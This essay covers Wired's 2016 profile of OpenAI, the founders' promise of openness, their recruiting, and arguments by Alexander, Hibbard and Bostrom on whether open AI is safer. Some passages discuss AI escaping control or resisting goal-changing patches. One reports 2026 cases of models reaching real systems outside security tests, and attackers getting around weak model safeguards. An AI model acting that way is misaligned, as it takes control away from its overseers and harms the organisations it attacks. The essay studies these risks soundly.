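# Cade Metz's 2016 Wired profile of OpenAI and the company's founding promise of openness

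## What the article described: a nonprofit laboratory that recruited by promising to share

"Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free" is a profile by the technology reporter Cade Metz of OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT. Wired published it on 27 April 2016, when OpenAI was a nonprofit less than five months old. Its founders meant to give its research away, partly to attract researchers and partly because they thought widely shared AI would be safer. People still read the article because it records the founders explaining that plan before they had much to give away, and later accounts of OpenAI's first hires rely on it. It is also relevant to whether OpenAI broke a promise, a question that Musk, one of the founders, eventually took to court.

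Openness here means publishing research, code, data or trained models so that outsiders can use them, and a laboratory can share some of these and not others. Open source software comes with code that anyone may use, change and pass on. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), even if its maker withholds the training data and code. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field.

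### What OpenAI promised in December 2015

OpenAI announced its plans on 11 December 2015. Its co-chairs were Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) called itself a non-profit research company that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Fortune (2015), reporting the launch that day, contrasted OpenAI with corporate laboratories, where researchers often shared their work in papers but their employers' commercial interests ultimately guided it.

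OpenAI made its commitments on sharing in two sentences. It would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. It would also collaborate freely with other institutions.

The announcement said researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, but it did not require them to. A researcher who withheld a result would have broken no rule, and neither would a manager who asked for silence. The patent clause is firmer, but it covers only what OpenAI chose to patent. Patent offices publish patents anyway, so the clause adds only permission to use the inventions. The list of what would be shared does not include data or trained models, and nothing in the announcement commits OpenAI to open weights.

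OpenAI's website now says the founders believed AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy of the press release posted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, instead has "as is possible safely". It is unclear which wording came first. The difference matters a little because "safely" would amount to a public reservation on launch day.

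The founders privately had reservations from the start. Musk's lawsuit made many of their emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that they have an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. In November he planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and to mention this in researchers' employment contracts. The announcement three weeks later included neither point.

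### The billion-dollar pledge

According to the announcement, OpenAI had $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, the companies Amazon Web Services and Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm. It expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Three days later, in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, Lashinsky (2015) described the plan as spending up to $1 billion, slowly, on non-commercial research that others could share.

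Brockman and Altman had originally planned to raise $100 million, a tenth of the announced figure, according to OpenAI's (2024) reply to Musk's lawsuit. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever the others did not. The $1 billion figure was therefore partly meant to persuade anyone who doubted that a nonprofit could compete.

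OpenAI had received $133.2 million in donations by 2021, according to tax filings cited by TechStory, a technology news site. None of it came from Y Combinator's research arm, and most arrived before OpenAI set up a for-profit division in 2019. OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given $100 million, but under oath he put the figure at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports. The $38 million figure is consistent with the other totals, since it leaves about $95 million from other donors. On these figures, OpenAI received about 13% of the money pledged, though the announcement had set no date for the rest.

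### Hiring against Google and Facebook

In early 2016, the founders thought talented people were their scarcest resource. Sutskever wrote to Musk that February that AI still lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that huge computer clusters help but matter less. Musk had told the new staff on launch day that recruitment was their most important consideration. On that view, a promise that attracts researchers is very valuable, even if it gives away things a company would normally sell.

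Sutskever was the first major recruit. Brockman, on his blog, traces OpenAI to an August 2015 dinner with Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a few others. He writes that he and Altman then began recruiting a team but still lacked a technical visionary. Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wanted Sutskever to stay at Google. In a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk said Sutskever "went back and forth" between the two sides, and called his agreement to join OpenAI the linchpin.

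EncycloReader, a site that reprints encyclopedia entries, summarises Wired's account of how Brockman recruited the rest of the team. He met Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning (in which layered networks learn from data instead of following hand-written rules), and drew up a list of the best researchers in the field. Nine of them became OpenAI's first employees in December 2015. The announcement names only eight staff besides Brockman, so the nine may have included him. It lists Bengio as an adviser rather than an employee.

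The launch post, which promised that OpenAI would publish its work, was also meant to recruit. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft and explained that it mostly had to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, and thought this was the best way to become a leading institution. Musk was blunter a few days before launch: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." His draft of the opening admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version dropped that phrase and called the work "difficult" instead. Both versions expressed the hope that the best people in the field would care most about the goal and the structure.

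How low was the pay? The first offer letters gave a salary of $175,000, together with a 0.25% stake in each batch of Y Combinator start-ups during the recruit's time there. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore other bids. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what the competition was paying:

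| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year |
|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million, a verbal offer from Facebook's AI laboratory |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google |
| John Schulman | $250,000 in total, an offer from DeepMind |

Zaremba gave up a great deal of money to accept OpenAI's $275,000, while Schulman gave up little or nothing, although he thought he could easily have negotiated DeepMind up to $300,000.

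Zaremba's case became the best known because he described it to Wired. He joined OpenAI after turning down "borderline crazy" offers of two to three times his market value. Brown quotes the phrase in a report for the website Inverse but takes it to describe OpenAI's own offer. Brockman's list suggests otherwise, since the extravagant sum on it came from Facebook. A Google employee also said in the article that he was willing to leave partly because of the strength of the group and, "to a very large extent", because of its mission.

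Recruiting depended on pay as well as the mission. That February, Brockman wrote to Musk that another candidate, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. He asked whether to hold firm. "Let's go higher," Musk answered, adding that either they got the best people in the world or DeepMind would whip them.

Two years later Metz, by then writing for The New York Times, obtained a tax filing that showed what OpenAI had paid its staff in 2016 (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). Sutskever received more than $1.9 million, and Goodfellow, who joined only in March, received more than $800,000. Both sums include signing bonuses. Pay and benefits for all 52 employees came to more than $7 million, out of total spending of about $11 million. The average was around $135,000 a head, but Sutskever, Goodfellow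 and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who made $425,000 after joining in June, together received over $3.1 million.

The recruits gave up money only in comparison with what the largest companies would have paid. Sutskever told Metz that he had refused offers worth several times what he accepted, and that others had too. Metz thought they accepted less because OpenAI appealed to idealists by promising to share much of its work and avoid making dangerous technology. He also noted that a nonprofit could not offer stock options. OpenAI could not offer its own stock, but the emails show the founders offering Y Combinator shares and an option to take SpaceX stock instead. The recruiting message was less effective at keeping people. Goodfellow returned to Google after 11 months, and Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, left to run AI at Musk's Tesla.

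### Why a promise to publish attracts researchers

Idealism is one explanation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more self-interested one the same year. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, starts from volunteers who write open source software in their free time. One reason they do it is that good public code demonstrates skill, and demonstrated skill raises a programmer's market value. AI researchers are in a similar position. A paper or a conference talk lets peers and future employers see what its author can do, whereas work that stays inside a company builds a reputation only inside that company. The most capable young researchers have the most to gain from showing off their abilities, so they should care most about being allowed to publish. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to refrain from trade secrecy, and the reason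 holds even if its managers care nothing for scientific progress or the general welfare. (Patents are a different matter, Bostrom adds, because a company can patent an idea and still publish it.)

Brockman's February email is weak evidence for Bostrom's argument. Apple let its AI researchers publish very little in those years. Brockman wrote that the company was offering people $550,000 in cash, but that he did not think anyone good was accepting. He gave no reason, and he was hardly a neutral observer.

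The argument explains less about why anyone would choose OpenAI over Google. As Bostrom notes, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work regularly at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. A young researcher could build a reputation there without taking a pay cut. OpenAI could also offer assurance about its motives, because it had no shareholders whose interests might one day require secrecy, and even its patents would be free to use. Openness helped make the mission believable, which is probably why the recruits talked about the mission and their colleagues and not about publication rights. The founders counted on openness to attract people, and Sutskever wrote privately in January 2016 that sharing everything was right, for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

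### What there was to share in April 2016

In the same month as the article, OpenAI released a public test version of OpenAI Gym, a platform for research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Gym supplied ready-made tasks, such as simple games, on which researchers anywhere could run their own learning programs and compare results. It was useful to researchers, and OpenAI could easily share it because it contained no powerful trained system that a rival could copy or a criminal misuse, and because wider use made OpenAI better known. All four of the big companies that Bostrom lists had also released open source platforms for building machine-learning systems.

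Before publication, Wired's fact checker asked whether it would be accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk a proposed answer on 21 March 2016, which is preserved in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. He wrote that giving the research away seemed the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research, though not necessarily the research itself. Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later.

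## The founders' argument that many AIs are safer than one, and the first objections

Wired's fact checker also asked Brockman whether OpenAI believed that putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best chance against a malicious AI in private hands. In his draft reply, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman cautiously agreed. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but he would not claim that OpenAI had all the answers.

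Musk and Altman had sounded more certain in December 2015, when the technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed them about the launch. Scott Alexander quoted the main exchange on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) and argued against it in the rest of the long essay.

### One AI or many

The founders' argument runs roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming, and nobody can prevent it.
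2. The worst outcome is that one company or person holds it alone, because nothing could then counteract it.
3. Most people are good.
4. Therefore, if a great many people have AI, the good majority will contain the few bad actors.

Altman believed the first premise before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, and that if it was going to happen, someone other than Google should do it first. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's own work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it to, but that everyone would be able to use it, not just Google. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said. This went well beyond the announcement, in which OpenAI only encouraged researchers to publish. He added that people who adapted the work would not have to share their versions. This weakens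 the argument a little, since Google could combine everything OpenAI released with what it knew privately and stay ahead.

Altman thought a single dominant AI might go wrong by itself or fall into the hands of someone malicious. Musk focused on the second danger when Altman interviewed him the following September in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). He said a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal a very powerful AI even if its owners meant well. On this view, the decency of Google's managers offers little protection.

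Levy asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman answered that humanity already restrains bad actors because most people are good and act collectively, and he expected "many, many AIs" to restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way.

The analogy depends on more than a good majority. The police can contain a criminal partly because he is not much stronger than they are, which is presumably why Brockman specified "about the same capabilities". Bostrom doubted that openness would produce such a balance. Defending also can't be much harder than attacking, and the AIs have to do what their owners want.

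Whether AIs will do what their owners want depends on the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. Musk's answer in the September interview required both openness, to spread AI widely, and a high-bandwidth link between the brain and the computer, which nobody had built. He said that if anyone who wanted to could merge with AI, there would be no separate AI to fear, "because we are the AI, collectively". He presented this as the best alternative he could think of, and allowed that somebody else might find a better one.

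### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander opens his essay with a fable. In 1920 a wealthy and well-informed group, worried that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, discovers a bomb that needs no uranium. Anyone could make one from the parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake in building it blows up the hemisphere. The group posts instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the bomb, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

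Levy's question assumes that the main danger is malice, but Alexander is more afraid of carelessness. If Dr. Evil really could control the first superintelligence, he writes, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because that is more control than he expects anyone to have. He instead imagines two other developers, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first.

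Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves time. The hope is that the best researchers will see what is at stake and join Dr. Good, giving that team a large enough lead to have time for testing. Publishing the team's research would give away that lead. If Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and posts them online, but holds off on building a superintelligence until the safety work is done, Dr. Amoral can download the findings and run them on a supercomputer without doing the research or the testing. The most careless developer in the world would then determine how fast everyone has to move.

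How bad this is depends on how suddenly AI improves. A hard takeoff is a very fast jump from modest AI to superintelligence. In Alexander's example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He gives two main reasons to take the idea seriously. First, by his reckoning, evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. Most of the differences in intelligence that matter in practice may therefore lie within a very narrow band. He also thinks some limits on human brains are rather silly, such as the width of the birth canal, which doesn't constrain computers. Once researchers knew the principles, they might get from cow to human, and then well past human, mostly by simulating more neurons.

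The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks. The people who built nuclear weapons had much the same brains as people who hunted with spears tens of thousands of years earlier, but far more accumulated knowledge. It is not obvious that an AI could acquire the equivalent in a month.

If there is a hard takeoff, Alexander argues, giving everyone an AI achieves nothing, because soon after the first useful AI appears, nobody will control any of them. A hard takeoff also makes the control problem much harder. Programmers normally find faults by releasing a program and seeing what goes wrong. Google Maps occasionally directs people off a cliff, for example, and Google patches it. An AI more powerful than its makers might resist a patch that would change its goals. The careful work therefore has to happen while the AI is still weak, and Dr. Amoral will not wait for that work to be finished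 if the program is public.

Alexander accepts that the founders have a case if AI improves slowly. The world would then probably contain many AIs at about the same level, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. The remaining question would be who controlled them, and he thinks OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" in that situation. His support therefore depends on two conditions, slow progress and easy control. In the version of the essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, he says outright that he thinks neither holds.

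He also doubts that the founders' plan would prevent anything terrible. Microsoft once looked like a permanent monopoly, but Apple and Google overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so he does not expect AI to be only for the rich. If a company became powerful enough to rival the government, the government would notice and step in. The exception would be an AI that could defeat an army before anyone could react and that still obeyed its owner. But in that case Dr. Evil would be a real danger, and OpenAI should not give him access to its research.

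This last point is the hardest for the founders to answer, because publication is most dangerous in the same scenario where a monopoly is most frightening. Alexander's trust in governments is easier to dispute, since a government could be the one controlling the AI.

Alexander ends the essay by hoping that OpenAI has a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman's private plan for board consent would have been such a process, but Alexander could not have known about it. A correspondent sent Musk the essay in January 2016, prompting a private exchange that later mattered to the dispute over OpenAI's secrecy.

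### Computing power and competition

Alexander assumes, without discussing it, that Dr. Amoral has the supercomputer he needs. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had helped to launch a petition for transparency in AI, thought this was a mistake. Hibbard (2016) argued in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions had. The winner of the race would already be using that power fairly efficiently, so neither the hardware nor the efficiency would have much room to grow explosively. Intelligence also depends on knowledge, which an AI can gain only by interacting with the world, and that takes time.

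Hibbard has a further argument against simply adding neurons. He reports that the diameter of the brain's network (roughly, how many connections separate one neuron from another) stays at about 2.6 across mammals whose brains differ ten-thousandfold in volume, because neurons in larger brains have more connections each. In a randomly wired network, keeping the diameter at 2.6 with ten times as many neurons takes about 24 times as many connections in total. If AI resembles brains in this respect, which is a large assumption, adding neurons would require a disproportionate increase in connections.

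He concludes that a fast takeoff is unlikely and that a secret project would be hard to hide. Open source might help Dr. Amoral get started, but governments could detect and stop him if the public overwhelmingly demanded transparency. That would be difficult for governments to do, especially if they were rivals.

Hibbard supports openness, but for a different reason than the founders. He expects a few large AIs rather than many roughly equal ones, because more intelligence earns more money, which buys more intelligence. He most fears that their owners will use them to manipulate people, for instance by working persuasion into ordinary conversation. He asks how anyone can know that Dr. Good is good, and he wants open source so that outsiders can check what the AI is for. Nobody could do this with the software that Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests.

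His point about computing power counts against Altman's argument as well as Alexander's. If only a few institutions can run the most powerful AI, publishing how to build it does little to help either Dr. Amoral or the good majority who are supposed to contain him.

A year later, Benjamin Hoffman objected to OpenAI's existence as well as its openness. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman (2017) argued that DeepMind had been comfortably ahead, and that a laboratory with such a lead can stop to check its work but loses that freedom once it has a credible rival. Each side trusts itself more than the other, sees the other hurrying, and cuts its own safety work to finish first. Publishing makes this worse by helping more competitors, some of whom may care less about safety than either laboratory.

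Most of this would also apply to an OpenAI that published nothing. It also assumes that DeepMind would otherwise have kept its lead and that Google would have used that lead to be cautious, which Altman and Musk did not believe. Hoffman himself thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work was highly relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he was happy for OpenAI to share its work, but he complained that the company was drawing money and attention away from people working directly on the control problem.

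### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Computer security offers a partial test of Altman's answer to Levy, because attackers and defenders now both have AI. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published on 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were combining red-teaming software, which testers use to attack a system and find its weak points, with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC had predicted in an earlier assessment that most groups would repurpose commercial and open-source models, and that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack.

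Attackers do not need the best models. At a hacker conference that month, Johnson reports, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described groups using older models whose safeguards are easy to get around. Even freely available models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, can become powerful hacking tools with the right software around them. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder named the target and asked for a way in, and the AI found and exploited a flaw in about 90 minutes. The availability of such models also limits Hibbard's argument, because building a capable model may take enormous computing power, but once somebody releases the trained weights, other people can use them with much less.

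So open models do empower Dr. Evil, and the remaining question is whether the good users are containing him. The NCSC officials wrote that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tools gave a typical attacker nothing he could not have obtained before. They did make his attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

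This is reassuring, but the NCSC mostly recommends routine maintenance, not the large numbers of good AIs that Altman described. The attacks were preventable, and many organisations failed to prevent them. David Chismon, one of the three officials, had explained in September why defenders can't simply rely on AI, in *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026). An attacker's AI gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or fails, and a failure does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI has no such signal and acts on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so somebody has to approve each step. Martin (2026) quotes him in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* as saying that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

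Good users can be at a disadvantage even when they outnumber bad ones and have equally good models. AI does help them. Software makers issued patches at record rates that summer, and the NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. Chismon thought agentic defence was not yet ready to rely on.

The reassurance may not last either. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw to find (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Advice that works against attackers with old open models may work less well once models of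 this strength are free to download.

None of this tests whether the argument holds for superintelligence. In the NCSC's cases, people chose the targets, the AI exploited known faults, and victims could repair the damage and carry on. Stopping nearly every attack is a good result against criminals, but it would not be enough to prevent the failure Alexander worried about, which would need to happen only once.

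The evidence on takeoff is more favorable to the founders so far. Martin reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Four companies with comparably capable models look more like Alexander's slow case than like one AI leaving the rest behind, though a jump could still come later. The same incidents are less reassuring about control. They involved developers and testers whose models got into systems outside the test, not a Dr. Evil, and having mostly good owners does not protect against an AI that its own owner cannot control.

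## Bostrom's analysis of which kinds of openness help and which harm

An AI that its owner cannot control and an AI that obeys a bad owner are different dangers, and a policy that reduces one can increase the other. Bostrom built his 2016 report on this distinction and kept it in the 2017 version in *Global Policy*. He separates the control problem from the political problem of ensuring that whoever gains power from advanced AI uses it for the common good. Musk and Altman's case for many AIs mostly addressed the political problem, while Alexander's reply mostly addressed control.

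Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He has little against it in the near term, because it spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. His doubts concern the period just before superintelligence, when openness might speed up AI development, make the race between developers closer, and let more outsiders take part.

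Bostrom thinks openness's effect on the speed of AI progress matters least, since a little more openness would change the pace only modestly. Whether speed is good also depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want superintelligence early, if it would greatly extend lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so extra openness would probably speed up the rest of AI more than safety research.

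### A race too close to pause

Bostrom's main argument against openness is that it would make the race to develop AI closer. Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up near the front.

If a method for controlling an AI depends on details of the finished system, nobody can develop it in advance. If designing, building and testing it takes six months once the rest of the system works, a team with a one-year lead can do the work and still be first, but a team with a two-month lead would end up four months behind a developer that may have done no safety work at all. Bostrom expects that a large enough group of competitors would include at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to wait.

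Alexander had made a similar argument about Dr. Amoral, but the six-month example shows more clearly that the lead has to be longer than the safety work takes. The example assumes that being first matters a great deal, but not that AI goes from cow to superhuman in a month. If a rival gained nothing lasting from being a few months ahead, losing the lead would be an ordinary commercial setback.

Safety can also reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that long enough for someone to find a better method or for governments to agree to keep the unsafe version off the market, but a developer in a close race could not. The costs companies have disclosed are much smaller. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts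 a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and the company said it would not bill customers for it. A leading company can absorb a 20% increase even when its rivals are close.

### Would many AIs restrain one another?

The founders hoped that if one AI went wrong, others of similar ability would contain it. Bostrom calls this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness, because having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests. He points out that the existence of many competing modern humans did little to protect other hominid species.

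The AIs might also share a flaw. If ten laboratories build on the same published code, and its method of giving an AI goals is faulty, the nine systems meant to restrain the tenth will have the same fault. Openness makes this more likely because it saves laboratories from having to invent their own designs. AIs can also fail together without sharing a flaw. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, fairly simple trading programs interacted in ways nobody had intended and helped make American share prices plunge within minutes.

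Even a real balance of power might not last, since one AI or a coalition could make a breakthrough that puts it permanently ahead. And if people want a balance, a single developer could build several AIs and match their abilities more carefully than rivals would. Bostrom admits that one developer's AIs would probably be more alike than those of separate developers, so this would not remove the problem of shared flaws.

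Bostrom then constructs a better version of the founders' argument. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs of the same design are safe together if they have different goals. A single developer has little reason to build an AI whose goals differ from the developer's, since that AI would not work purely for the developer. Separate developers would produce AIs with different goals without trying to. Their AIs might then compete for human customers, as companies do. But companies compete under a state that enforces the law, and it is unclear who would police the AIs. Without such a state, he suggests, the better comparison is seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the great powers and humans as small principalities hoping to join the winning side.

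### The case for a singleton

Bostrom worries about a world of many independent powers even if every AI obeys its owner. He calls the alternative a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. It could be a dictatorship or an arrangement in which many people's wishes shape the future. The agency need only be able to solve major problems of global coordination.

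He wants one mainly because some future technology may strongly favour attack. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment and prohibitively expensive to protect against it. Someone will eventually release it, perhaps by accident or in a war, and the good intentions of every other group won't prevent the damage. If each group that could make the organism had an independent 1% chance of releasing it in a given decade, the chance of at least one release in that decade would be about 10% with ten groups and about 63% with a hundred.

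He also fears that competition could harm digital minds. Owners would have an incentive to keep copying digital workers until one more copy earned only what it cost to run. If such workers can suffer, a country that protected them would lose business to countries that did not, and only global coordination could prevent this.

These considerations count against openness only if the single agency in control is tolerable. A bad singleton would have no rival to correct it, and Musk feared something close to this from Google.

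### What openness protects

Bostrom accepts Musk's central political claim that if many developers are close to the front, one of them is less likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He finds this attractive, and notes in a footnote that it should appeal particularly to people thinking about their own interests. A future civilisation could be so rich that getting any share of its wealth would matter far more to a person than the size of that share. Such a person might accept a more dangerous race for a better chance of getting a share.

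Openness also lets outsiders examine an AI's safety and help improve it, just as it lets them help make the AI more capable. Their criticism should be especially useful for safety, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Developers who overestimate what their system can do find out when it fails a task, but those who overestimate how safe it is may see no evidence until something goes badly wrong. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, since it benefits everyone, while the profits from better performance go mostly to the developer.

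An unusually careful group might do worse if it lets in careless outsiders. OpenAI's founders could have used this to justify secrecy, but Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic "whether or not they really are so".

The third benefit is goodwill. A developer that expects to share in the benefits of AI even if a rival builds it first has less reason to cut safety work. Developers may also find it easier to cooperate if a culture of sharing takes hold or they make promises they cannot easily withdraw. In the six-month example, a rival that was sure of its share might let the leader finish the tests. Openness may therefore reduce the desire to overtake the leader even as it shrinks the leader's margin, but Bostrom gives more weight to the lost ability to pause. He also tentatively judges that, for anyone mainly concerned with preventing human extinction,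 a closer race makes the political problem worse, largely because it makes a singleton less likely.

### Why publishing all but the last idea helps small groups

Openness might even help a small group capture the future. Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a model that he calls "too simple to be realistic". Building an AI takes k key ideas. Each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. A lone researcher working for y years finds a particular idea with probability

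p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and finds all k of them with probability p^k. A group of n researchers who share everything with one another finds each idea with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

and all of them with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. Take r = 0.01, so that a given idea takes a hundred researcher-years on average, with five years of work and a group of ten:

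| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher | Group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 39% | about 8 times |
| 3 | 0.012% | 6.1% | about 525 times |

When three ideas are missing and everyone keeps secrets, the lone researcher must find all three without help, and the chance of doing so is about one in 8,600. The group is roughly eight times as likely to find each idea, and this advantage multiplies across the three. If somebody publishes two of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises about 420-fold, to roughly one in 20, while the group's rises only about sixfold.

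The group is still eight times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher, but it has ten times as many people. Ten researchers working separately have the same 39% chance that at least one of them finds the last idea. When all three ideas are secret, the ten have only about a 0.1% chance, against the group's 6.1%. Publishing all but the last idea therefore removes the advantage of working in a large organisation, and anyone could win, even a team of three.

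This matters most if enough computers are already widespread when someone finds the last idea needed, because a small group could then go from nothing to a very powerful AI quickly. The model leaves out computing power. If that is the scarce resource, publishing the ideas instead favours governments and rich companies, which can buy the most of it. Some people would welcome that, since governments and established institutions may represent more people than a successful start-up does. Bostrom did not claim to know which resource would be scarce, and he concluded that openness could increase or decrease the influence of those already in power.

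### Verdicts by kind

Because the effects differ so much, Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately:

| What a developer shares | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good early on, probably harmful close to superintelligence | The leader has less time for safety work |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks out | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
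| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals have more reason to trust one another |

Computer security shows why the condition on safety methods matters. The research organisation Epoch AI used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, and fixes for dangerous AI systems might do the same.

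Bostrom's judgment of openness about science and code depends on timing. If superintelligence is far off, anything a laboratory publishes now will have spread widely before the final stage, so publishing it does little harm. A laboratory could then start open and close later, gaining the early benefits while avoiding the later dangers. But it would lose the strongest political reason for being open. "If a policy of openness is reversible", Bostrom writes, it cannot credibly commit anyone to share the fruits of advanced AI. Rivals would know that the laboratory could stop sharing just when its work became most valuable, so they would have as much reason to hurry as before.

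Brockman had described a reversible policy of this kind in his reply to Wired's fact checker. He also said that OpenAI would always give away the benefits, which suggests a possible solution, since a laboratory can bind itself to share the proceeds of AI without publishing the code. Bostrom mentions that rivals could align their interests by holding stock in each other or pledging to collaborate. A statement of intent alone, however, is a much weaker commitment than a shareholding.

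Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute that August, agrees that the answer depends on the kind of openness, but she divides technical information further. She considers papers and data more essential to research than code. She also considers them less dangerous, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. A neural network, for example, may need a lot of tuning that the paper does not fully describe. She thinks releasing all the code for an AGI before extensive testing would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily shut it down, but that releasing no code would also be a mistake. She proposes publishing the objective function, which specifies the AI's goal, without the optimiser, which works out how to achieve it. The public could then check the goal without being able to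 build the system. Because outsiders can hardly verify how much a company shares, she wanted the leading companies to agree on joint guidelines.

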